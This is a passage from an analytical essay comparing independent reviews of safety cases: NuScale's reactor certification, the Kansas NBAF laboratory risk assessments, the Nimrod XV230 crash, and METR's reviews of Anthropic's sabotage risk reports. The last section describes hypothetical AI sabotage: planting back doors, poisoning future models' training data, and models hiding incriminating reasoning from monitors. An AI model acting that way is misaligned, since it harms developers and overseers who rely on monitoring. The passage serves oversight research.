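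An excluded issue gets none of this protection. In the chlorine store example from the first section, an inspector who approves the store on condition that the detector passes a test at −10 °C has accepted the detector, and a pass ends the matter. If the inspector instead excludes the detector from the approval, there is no finding about it. Whoever builds the store must then make the case for the detector from the beginning, the inspector may reject it, and the neighbours may object.

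When it certified NuScale's design, the NRC accepted the design of the emergency cooling valves, relying on a requirement that the valves pass qualification tests before installation. It made no finding that the steam-generator tubes would survive the oscillations.

The NRC treated the boron problem as resolved instead of excluding it from the certificate, so finality covers the design features and analyses behind that finding. An applicant could argue that March-Leuba's demand for further analysis comes too late. The NRC can still examine operational requirements, because the certificate treats them as unresolved, and these surely include the procedure for refilling a vessel. The applicant will also have to confirm the assumptions in the risk analysis. But if no procedure was safe enough and the module needed another design change, the NRC would have to meet the strict criteria for ordering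 one. The committee's most serious caveat therefore has less legal protection than the issue of the openings in the shield wall, which the certificate left out.

A separate dispute, over how the reactor building would withstand an earthquake, took longer to close. Someone raised it in September 2020 through the NRC's procedure for "differing professional opinions". A review panel and the director of the office responsible for the review upheld the original finding. The submitter appealed to the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, who ordered the office in February 2022 to document its evaluation of one disputed method. In May the office's director concluded that the method was acceptable and that the evaluation needed no update. Although the procedure allowed an appeal, the office whose work was in question made the final technical judgement.

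### The uprated design

NuScale next sought approval for a more powerful version, the US460. Each module produces 250 megawatts of heat, up from 160, so analyses of the smaller module do not automatically apply. For example, ACRS members reviewed a new revision of NuScale's model of coolant-loss accidents, although the committee had found an earlier revision acceptable in March 2020.

The committee again saw the staff's work before it was final. NRC's *Engineered Safety Features*, a draft chapter of the new evaluation, carries a warning that the agency's managers and lawyers have not finished reviewing it and that it is not an official position. At this stage, reviewers can still change a document without making the agency reverse itself. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) dates the committee's report on the US460 to 21 May 2025, and the NRC approved the design later that month.

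This was a standard design approval, which the staff issue without making a rule, and it did not amend the 2023 certificate. The three exclusions still apply to anyone who wants to build the smaller module with that certificate, while a customer for the US460 relies on the new approval and the staff's evaluation behind it. A reader who wants to follow the shield wall, gas line or steam generator issue from one design to the other has to compare two sets of evaluation chapters, whereas Britain's online table of EPR issues is much easier to use.

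### A narrower committee

On 23 May 2025, two days after the committee's report on the US460, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Committee Narrows Focus for December Meeting Sessions* (2025), a summary of an official notice, reports that the order cuts the committee's functions to the minimum necessary and restricts which permitting and licensing issues it reviews. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* (2025) describes the remaining issues as new and important, and suggests that the change may speed up reviews and cut costs. In November 2025, the committee still had the construction permit for the Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming on its agenda. In April 2026, according to ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026), it was still concentrating on the functions that statute requires.

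The NuScale review offers some support for the change. Before its final report, the committee wrote about 25 letters on the design, including one on whether another company's methods for analysing fuel also suited NuScale's fuel. The staff had already evaluated these subjects, and a part-time committee that reads everything has less time for the few questions where it can add something. The committee seems to have reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when it chose its five focus areas partly to finish the review faster.

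The boron problem, however, is evidence against limiting the committee's review to novel issues picked beforehand. The first small modular reactor would surely have counted as new, so the committee would probably have reviewed it even under the order. But the boron problem might not have counted as new, because steam leaves boron behind in any reactor that boils borated water. Members saw the danger only when they considered the cooling system, the operators' actions and the risk analysis together. Someone picking the novel issues beforehand, from an evaluation with no open items, could easily have missed it.

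A narrower role could also keep the committee from reviewing caveats it has postponed. An application to build a NuScale plant would probably still come before it. But the valve tests only have to be finished before installation, and the plant's own risk analysis before operators load the fuel. Both could be finished after the NRC has issued the license, when the committee may no longer have a reason under the order to review them.

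## The National Academies' reviews of an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

Congress gave the US nuclear safety committee a standing duty to review reactor designs, but it ordered a separate review for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) and froze the construction money until the reviewers had reported. NBAF was to study dangerous animal diseases, including some that kill people, on a site beside Kansas State University's veterinary college in Manhattan, Kansas. The government built the laboratory even though two successive committees had declined to endorse its risk assessment.

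The main worry was foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, pigs, deer and other cloven-hoofed animals. It rarely infects people, but Congress's audit office called it the most infectious animal disease known (GAO, 2009). The United States has had no outbreak since 1929. Since 1937 the law had kept research on the virus off the mainland, and from 1954 government scientists worked on it at Plum Island, nearly two miles off Long Island. Plum Island has no livestock outside the laboratory, whereas Manhattan, Kansas, is in the middle of the country's beef industry.

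### What the law withheld

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose the Kansas site in January 2009. GAO criticised how the department had modelled the spread of the virus on the wind, and said that its economic analysis ignored the effects of an outbreak on the domestic market. Congress responded in the department's budget for 2010. The National Academies reprint the clause, which barred DHS from committing construction money until 30 days after it had sent Congress two things:

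- a risk assessment for the Kansas site, together with the results of a review by the National Academy of Sciences;
- a report on how the government would issue a permit for work with live foot-and-mouth virus, with plans for an emergency response.

The clause required a review but not a favourable one. Even if the reviewers found the assessment worthless, the money would become available 30 days after the paperwork arrived, unless Congress acted again.

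### How the Academies pick reviewers

The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the government under a charter from Congress. At the time, they did so through the National Research Council, which assembled a new committee of volunteers for each study. DHS paid for the review under a contract required by law, but the Academies chose the committee members.

A 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets the rules for such committees. The Academies must publish the proposed members' names and short biographies and let the public comment. They must try to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and disclose any conflict they decide is unavoidable. They must also balance the membership. In practice, the Academies treat a conflict, usually a financial interest in the outcome, differently from a strong opinion. A person with a strong opinion may serve if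 others on the committee offset it.

The Academies send the committee's draft to outside experts, whose names the committee does not learn until publication. The committee has to answer their comments, and someone outside the committee checks that it has. The sponsoring agency has no right to change the conclusions. These rules protect the reviewers' financial and organisational independence better than the arrangement at Brookhaven, where the laboratory's director picked the panel.

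The committee could judge only whether the risk assessment was adequate and valid. It could not carry out its own assessment or say whether Manhattan, Kansas, was a good place for the laboratory.

The committee also advised DHS before the assessment began, when DHS sent it a draft work plan and 28 written questions. The plan dealt almost entirely with foot-and-mouth virus escaping through the air. The committee recommended covering other diseases and other routes, such as waste water and fomites (contaminated objects and clothing), which had caused recent escapes elsewhere. DHS accepted the recommendations. This improved the assessment, but it also meant that the committee later judged work it had helped to plan.

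### Where the 70% came from

DHS delivered its assessment on 30 June 2010, and the committee published its review that November. Newspapers quoted a chance of nearly 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years, a figure DHS had not emphasized. In a follow-up letter of 28 July, DHS had described the laboratory as posing "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus reaching the country from elsewhere.

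The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of the 2010 report, rejected that comparison because DHS had never estimated the risk from elsewhere. DHS had also not added up its own risks over the laboratory's lifetime. If the chance of an escape that causes infection is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

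A total probability of 70% corresponds to a *p* of about 2.4%, or one in 42. An event whose risk sounds tolerable for a single year is therefore more likely than not to happen over the life of the building.

Two scenarios accounted for the 70%: the virus leaving on a contaminated object, and a worker without a respirator carrying it out in their nose or throat. The second contributed about half. If they contributed equally, each would have a yearly chance of about 1.2%, and either one alone would still give a 45% chance over 50 years.

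The committee thought the true risk could be significantly higher. DHS had not accounted for the daily washing of animal pens at NBAF, which would throw virus into the air and put a heavy load on the filters. It had also ignored the veterinary clinics next door, full of sick animals on short visits, and the staff who would move between the university's buildings and the laboratory.

The estimated cost of an outbreak, $9 billion to $50 billion, had similar problems. DHS had modelled the spread of the disease in only seven states and only among cattle and pigs. It had also assumed that officials could find and cull 120 to 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe.

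The committee found that many of the department's conclusions were legitimate but that the assessment as a whole was "not entirely adequate or valid". According to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010), the chairman, Ronald Atlas, called the assessment "an excellent first step". In the first section's terms, the committee refused to endorse the safety case because the evidence was inadequate. It did not find that the laboratory would be unsafe, and it agreed that the country needed such a laboratory.

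### From 70% to 0.11%

Congress acted again, telling DHS to correct the assessment, ordering a second review and freezing the construction money until that review was complete. The new version, which DHS submitted in February 2012, put the chance of an accidental release of foot-and-mouth virus at 0.11% over 50 years, or one in 46,000 a year. The estimated yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100.

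The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, published by a second committee in June 2012, called the new version a substantial improvement. DHS had switched to event trees, a standard method that follows an accident step by step and gives each safeguard a probability of working or failing. It had examined 142 events that could lead to a release, a list the committee considered nearly complete. The building plans, by then 65% finished, also appeared sound to the committee. A better design might explain some of the fall in risk.

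Most of the committee's objections concerned the numbers that DHS had put into the event trees. In the new assessment, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely to cause a release as everyday operations, which left everyday operations with a risk of about one in a million a year. In 2010 the two leading scenarios, both operational, had a combined risk of one in 42. Although nobody had yet worked in the building, the estimated risk from ordinary work had fallen more than 20,000-fold in two years.

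For example, DHS now assumed that everyone handling infected animals would wear an N95 mask, and that the masks would fail 2.5% of the time. The National Research Council committee traced this rate to a study of people wearing masks in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, in which about 75% of the masks had failed. DHS had also cited laboratory tests, but these did not account for head movements or unusual faces. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the committee put the failure rate in a published study, apparently the same one, at about 25%, and objected that DHS had divided it by ten on the grounds that NBAF would require masks to fit. The two passages are hard to reconcile, but by either figure DHS's rate was at least ten times lower than the published one.

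The committee also doubted that workers needed the masks. Laboratories around the world worked without them, and in experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright, a British laboratory, showering and changing clothes had been enough to stop people carrying a couple of strains of the virus from one animal room to another. This suggests that the first assessment may have overstated the danger from workers without masks, which made up about half of the 70%. The total could still have been too low, as the first committee warned, because DHS had left out some pathways, but it could also have been too high.

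DHS's assumptions about the amount of virus were also weak. For spills, it assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. According to the committee, scientists growing the virus in cell cultures typically work with between 100,000 and 10 million, and occasionally 100 million. DHS's figure was about 3 to 300 times too low for typical cultures. DHS had used data from only one kind of cell because a 1966 paper called it the most sensitive, although researchers had since used others with excellent results. For virus in the air, DHS relied on two studies of what animals breathe out and left out at least four that had found much higher concentrations.

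DHS also assumed, with little justification, that in at least one pathway NBAF's staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories. It treated safety equipment as either working perfectly or not working at all, so the calculation did not account for a filter gradually losing effectiveness.

Other mistakes overstated the risk. For earthquakes, DHS used a measure of slow shaking, although a low building is more vulnerable to fast shaking. This raised the estimated probability perhaps twentyfold. For tornadoes, it assumed that winds of 260 to 280 miles an hour would release all of the available virus, without analysing how the reinforced building would behave.

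These errors do not cancel out. Suppose DHS had underestimated each of three factors in its operational risk tenfold. Correcting them would multiply that risk by 1,000 and bring it to about 5% over 50 years. Removing earthquakes and tornadoes from the calculation would subtract only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Failures with a common cause

DHS had treated all events in its calculation as independent, which the committee thought could seriously understate the risk. The committee gave no figures, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be.

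Workers at a laboratory leave the animal rooms 10,000 times a year. Virus gets out only if three things go wrong on the same exit: a worker cuts the shower short, nobody disinfects the worker's contaminated glasses, and the colleague at the door fails to notice. Each happens on one exit in 100. If they are independent, all three happen together on one exit in a million, so the laboratory should expect one escape a century.

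Now suppose that one exit in 100 falls on a badly understaffed shift, when everyone is in a hurry and each step fails one time in five. On other shifts, each step fails about 0.81% of the time, so the overall rate is still one in 100. The chance that all three fail together is

(0.01 × 0.2³) + (0.99 × 0.0081³) ≈ 0.00008

or about one in 12,400. The laboratory should now expect roughly four escapes every five years, about 80 times as many as before. Almost all of them would happen on the understaffed shifts.

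An inspector who checked the failure rate of each step separately would find one in 100 in both cases. To see the difference, the inspector would have to check whether the failures happen on the same days. The mistake can also misdirect safety spending, since in this example another member of staff would help more than a better shower.

### Why the committee rejected the number

DHS rarely changed a doubtful assumption and reran the calculation, which would have shown how much that assumption mattered. The committee often could not reproduce the results because DHS had presented its methods and data unevenly. The committee also had no time to check every event tree, so it examined at least three in detail.

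The committee also distrusted the result, because such tiny risks are out of line with experience of most complex industrial systems. Ord and colleagues made a similar objection to the LHC's safety case, that a very small calculated risk may be smaller than the chance of a flaw in the calculation. The committee concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risks. Members' remarks in KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* (2012), which included "Not trustworthy," were blunter.

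The committee's instructions limited how useful this verdict could be. The committee said that 0.11% was probably too low but gave no figure of its own, so members of Congress could not learn from either report whether the risk was nearer to 1% or 50%. Reviewers who produce their own estimate have a number to defend, which is a good reason to keep them from producing one. But after two reviews, Congress still had no estimate that an independent body was willing to support.

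### What became of the caveats

The second committee followed up several of the first committee's objections, which makes its report the nearest thing NBAF had to an issue register:

| Objection or request in 2010 | Position in 2012 |
|---|---|
| DHS gave no total risk for the laboratory's lifetime | DHS supplied one, and the committee rejected it |
| The tornado method depended too much on the user's judgement | DHS adopted a state-of-the-art method but did not analyse the building's strength |
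| The model of an epidemic was too optimistic | Improved, with large uncertainties remaining |
| The assessment of the most dangerous pathogens was inadequate | Still inadequate, because it covered only the handling of large animals |
| There was no account of how officials would detect an escape quickly | No sign that DHS or the Department of Agriculture would provide the means |
| Key staff should train for a year at similar laboratories | No training plans in the assessment, although the law required them |

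DHS was responsible for the corrections in the table, and the committee judged them. This arrangement ended after June 2012. The freeze had lasted only until the second review was complete, and the committee had no further task.

DHS had postponed work on three areas that the committee considered critical. It proposed to address them after construction had begun, when the laboratory was closer to opening. The National Academies warned that risks left out of the assessment might therefore be discovered only later. Postponing work can be reasonable, as it was for some details of the EPR's control systems in Britain, where the regulator could still refuse consent at a later stage. The two NBAF committees had no power to refuse consent.

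Resolving other caveats depended on people outside DHS. The 2012 figures assumed that federal, state and local authorities would have much better plans for detecting and containing an outbreak by 2020, when the laboratory was due to open. They also assumed there would be enough money to maintain the building and its equipment for decades. Only Congress could provide that money, and it could not commit future Congresses to doing so.

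Kansas politicians wanted construction to go ahead. In March 2012, Senator Pat Roberts said that the new assessment should be enough to release the construction money, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reported a joint statement that he, the state's other senator and its governor issued on the day of the second committee's verdict. The committee had given them some support by praising the building plans and calling the laboratory's planned research critical. But it had also warned against confusing the quality of the plans with the quality of the risk assessment, and the fact that the research is needed does not show that Manhattan is a safe place to do it.

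Construction of the main laboratory began in 2015. The Department of Agriculture later took over the project from DHS and dedicated the building in May 2023. The laboratory needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Department of Agriculture runs jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, before it can work with the most dangerous pathogens. The programme's inspectors can address some of the committees' practical concerns by checking the filters, the training and the waste treatment, but their approval would not establish whether the chance of an escape is closer to 0.11% or 70%. The programme is also only partly external, because the Department of Agriculture owns the laboratory.

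## The Nimrod safety case and the crash of 2006

The independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, signed it off without reading the reports behind it. Those reports already listed, as still open, the hazard that caused the 2006 crash and killed fourteen people. The committees that reviewed the Kansas laboratory's risk assessment, by contrast, read it closely and refused to endorse it.

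On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over southern Afghanistan. Minutes after it refuelled in mid-air, a fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and everyone on board died.

Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military Board of Inquiry worked for seven months from photographs and recovered recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling, or leaked from a coupling or pipe, and collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. A hot-air duct running through the bay ignited the fuel.

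In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes of the crash. He published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. According to its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and he thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling.

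Three design decisions over twenty years had brought fuel and heat together. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack, with more hot ducting, in about 1979, and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Both companies' aircraft businesses later became part of BAE Systems, so when the Ministry of Defence hired BAE to do most of the work on the safety case, BAE was looking for flaws in designs it had inherited.

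### Three organisations and a hazard log

Work on the safety case began in 2001, and from September 2002 regulations required one for every military aircraft. BAE carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft's support and airworthiness, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took until 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

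The project team was BAE's customer, and it also wrote the last phase of the safety case and accepted the result. It never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role.

The hazard log is the central record in a military safety case. The Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, defines it as a continually updated record of a system's hazards and possible accidents, including how the risk of each is being managed. It serves the same purpose as an issue register, like the one Britain's nuclear regulator published for the EPR. But a project team keeps its own hazard log and can close an entry without the agreement of anyone outside the team.

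In the Nimrod log, an "open" hazard was one on which work remained to be done, and an "unclassified" hazard was one with no risk rating. A risk rating normally combines an accident's severity with its likelihood, so even a catastrophic accident can count as tolerable if someone rates it as improbable enough.

BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The two groups overlap, since Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed and air-conditioning ducts, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for "further work".

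An unfinished log can be acceptable. American regulators wrote a safety evaluation of the NuScale reactor with open items in it, then worked through them. BAE, however, presented its work as complete. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that they could sign off the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

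Neither QinetiQ nor the project team found this out by asking. QinetiQ sent someone it had not adequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

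The project team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he thought it should have been graded higher, which would have required further action. The meeting that categorised the hazards took place in August 2004, according to a BBC report of the inquest reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

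The team accepted a residual doubt without properly assessing it. The fire hazard had a status and a rating on paper, so it looked much like one that somebody had investigated.

In November 2004, the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. The safety case was still unfinished, so there was time to look at H73 again. The accident could have been prevented at several points:

| Check | What it could have shown | What happened |
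|---|---|---|
| BAE's hazard analysis | Fuel could reach a very hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression | BAE left H73 open and unclassified |
| Advice from crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss | How the aircraft leaked and refuelled in practice | Nobody involved them, and few knew that the safety case existed |
| The handover meetings | How many hazards were still open | BAE did not say, and the others did not ask |
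| QinetiQ's sign-off | The same, from BAE's reports | QinetiQ signed without reading them |
| The project team's rating of H73 | That the risk of fire was not tolerable | The team rated it tolerable |
| The duct rupture on XV227 | That the ducting could fail in service | Managers missed the warning |

Judging hazard H73 correctly required some engineering knowledge, but any reader could have found that the safety case was incomplete by counting the open entries. That alone should have been enough to stop the sign-off.

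### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had no reason to expect to learn anything from a safety case, and they treated it as paperwork.

A long service record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2004 the fleet had flown with the full combination of hazards for about 15 years. If the chance of a catastrophic fire somewhere in the fleet were one in 20 each year, the chance of getting through 15 years without one would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, yet the same risk would give a 40% chance of losing an aircraft over the next ten years. The past record was also a weaker guide to future risk because the aircraft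 were getting older and the RAF was flying them harder than before, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The Brookhaven physicists who cited years without an "issue" at their collider relied on the same kind of evidence.

Haddon-Cave also blamed the organisation around the project team. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a ministry preoccupied with saving money. Its logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20% in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the layer of airworthiness management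 above him.

Haddon-Cave wrote that these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. He criticised ten individuals: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. This seems fair, but it leaves open the question of remedies, because a better format for safety cases would not have given an overstretched team more time to read them.

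BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel is uncertain, since Haddon-Cave only ranked the possibilities by likelihood, but this has no bearing on whether BAE disclosed its open hazards. QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and said it would try to learn from it. *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, also on the Centre's website, gives a fuller apology and accepts "full responsibility" for failures to follow internal procedures. It appears to be BAE's statement, since it concerns the company's work on the Nimrod safety review between 2001 and 2004. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised on behalf of the ministry and the RAF on the day the Review came out, according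 to Wired-Gov.

### Risk cases and a new authority

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and what they were meant to show. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The regulator and the armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case, owned by the regulator and supported by a single risk register.

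This would have removed the contractor's influence but made the review somewhat less independent, because a regulator that owns a risk case has a stake in it. Someone else would have to review it sceptically.

On 17 December 2009 Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the government would respond. His main subjects were a military aviation authority, the management of airworthiness and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The resulting Military Aviation Authority now regulates every aircraft on the military register.

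Under the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* requires the people accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft to use a safety case to demonstrate how they manage that risk. This places responsibility with the operators, whom the Nimrod case had left out. But the manual still uses the name "safety case" and defines one as a compelling argument that a system "is safe", the framing that Haddon-Cave had wanted to abandon.

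The manual also contains the best evidence on the effect of the reforms, and it is not encouraging. The authority's audits found that the development and use of a robust safety case was "poorly defined and, consequently, poorly understood". Too often, a safety case was just a store of evidence with no argument to connect it. The authority commissioned research into the problem and accepted the recommendations, which were reported in October 2016, seven years after the Review. One was that the authority should be able to endorse safety cases at key stages of a programme and before an aircraft joins the register. The audits show that somebody was now checking the substance of safety cases, but they cannot show whether military flying became safer.

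Other changes address particular failures in the Nimrod case. In a contract notice for an independent safety auditor, the Ministry of Defence required the auditor to attend three two-day workshops on hazards and promised a login to the hazard log, which would let the auditor see directly which hazards are open. Guidance from the AAPWG, a military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that a modified or long-serving aircraft will probably need a "zonal" hazard analysis of the whole airframe. This analysis examines how the systems in each compartment could affect one another, so it is well suited to a bay that contains both fuel pipes and a hot duct. Outside aviation, ONR's guide for inspectors of nuclear safety cases includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings.

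### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), a working paper circulating by 2011, she argues that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the danger that Barrett and colleagues saw in safety cases for AI. She would instead have engineers and reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. If they try seriously and fail, there is better reason to trust the system.

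More worryingly, Leveson argues that the bias spreads from the writers of safety cases to their reviewers. In a mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, when the regulator should be an adversary. A reviewer who works through a list of claims will check each one but may never think of one that is missing.

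Haddon-Cave's findings partly support her. He complained that military safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of drawing a safety case as a tree of claims, because it starts from the conclusion. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. But Haddon-Cave told his audience in 2017 that safety cases, properly used, were "invaluable".

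Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write a safety case at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. Tim Kelly, a leading proponent of the method, had warned that too few people had the skills to challenge a safety case's assumptions. His reasons for writing safety cases, given in *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), offer an answer to the larger objection: developers know more about their products than regulators do, and without a safety case much of their reasoning stays implicit. An explicit argument is easier for an adversarial reviewer to challenge than a collection of test results.

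Others doubted that the bias was specific to safety cases. Peter Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if it was such a problem, the engineers who approve designs in American civil aviation did not suffer from it "in spades". A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), reported that companies present the same arguments about the same equipment to civil-aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and that the assessors approach them in the same way. If that is typical, abolishing safety cases would do little to reduce the bias. But this is one professional's impression, and assessors are poorly placed to notice their own bias.

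Another contributor thought the danger was real but that "confirmation bias" was the wrong name for it. People may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest colleagues obviously worked hard on it. Haddon-Cave had seen the same problem in how safety cases were written, with consultants padding them to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor".

The Nimrod case does not fit Leveson's account as neatly as her supporters suggest. The belief that the aircraft was safe came from 30 years of flying and predated any safety case. The safety case process also listed the fatal hazard, but BAE and the project team failed to assess and close it properly. QinetiQ never opened BAE's reports, so it cannot have absorbed BAE's mindset from them.

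Her remedy might still have worked, for a simpler reason. An adviser can sign a statement that a safety case is acceptable without reading it, but would have to open the reports, which included H73, to list the ways the aircraft could catch fire.

Experiments are needed to show whether reviewers generally find more faults when they set out to prove a system unsafe, but this debate has mostly relied on accidents and professional experience. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main published criticisms of safety cases, and notes that little was known even about what safety experts think of them. Opinions would not settle the question anyway. A direct test would plant the same faults in copies of one safety case, ask half the reviewers to check the argument and the other half to show that the system is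 dangerous, and count the faults each group finds. It would also have to count false alarms, because reviewers who look for danger may report many faults that don't exist. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities, not just safety cases, are effective or worth their cost.

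## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, publishes risk reports that set out its argument for how large a given risk from its models is. These reports serve as safety cases. Since 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has reviewed several of them in whole or in part. Unlike QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it, METR read Anthropic's arguments closely, asked for unpublished evidence and published pages of disagreements. It still agreed each time that the risk was low, although in one case it found that Anthropic's evidence did not show this.

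### The terms of the reviews

Anthropic itself chose METR, which had been testing Claude models since 2023, to review its risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which announced the first review, described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later take on. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though Anthropic and other developers give it access to their models and free tokens (the units used to measure model usage). Donations fund METR, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

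METR doesn't depend on a fee, but it needs access, which a developer can withdraw. It also advises AI companies on their safety policies, so it may share some of the assumptions behind the arguments it reviews.

What METR could see and publish changed from one review to the next:

| Review | Non-public material METR received | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full report, internal test data, written answers, one staff interview | A check for confidential information, under a non-disclosure agreement |
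| March 2026, sabotage | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto the review |
| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, data on the pace of research, an internal review | Could redact or veto the review |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto the review |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, about 11 weeks with internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

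While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its agreement would depend on. One was that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the model's written reasoning looked misleadingly innocent. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR completed only one interview before publication, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

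The checklist also uncovered a possible problem with how Claude models were trained. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's monitors check it for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on this reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

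Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report. METR read a draft of that review while working on its own, and Anthropic published both. That team presumably knew more than METR about how Anthropic trains its models. Reading the draft must have saved METR time, but it may also have steered METR towards the same weak points.

METR also compared the public report with the full one and found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. Readers can't verify this themselves, but they have the word of an outside reviewer that Anthropic made no undisclosed cuts.

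### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

The first report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Three general claims supported its conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible:

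- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It raised nine minor issues and three it called "significant", meaning disagreements that create real uncertainty about a claim but do not threaten the main conclusion.

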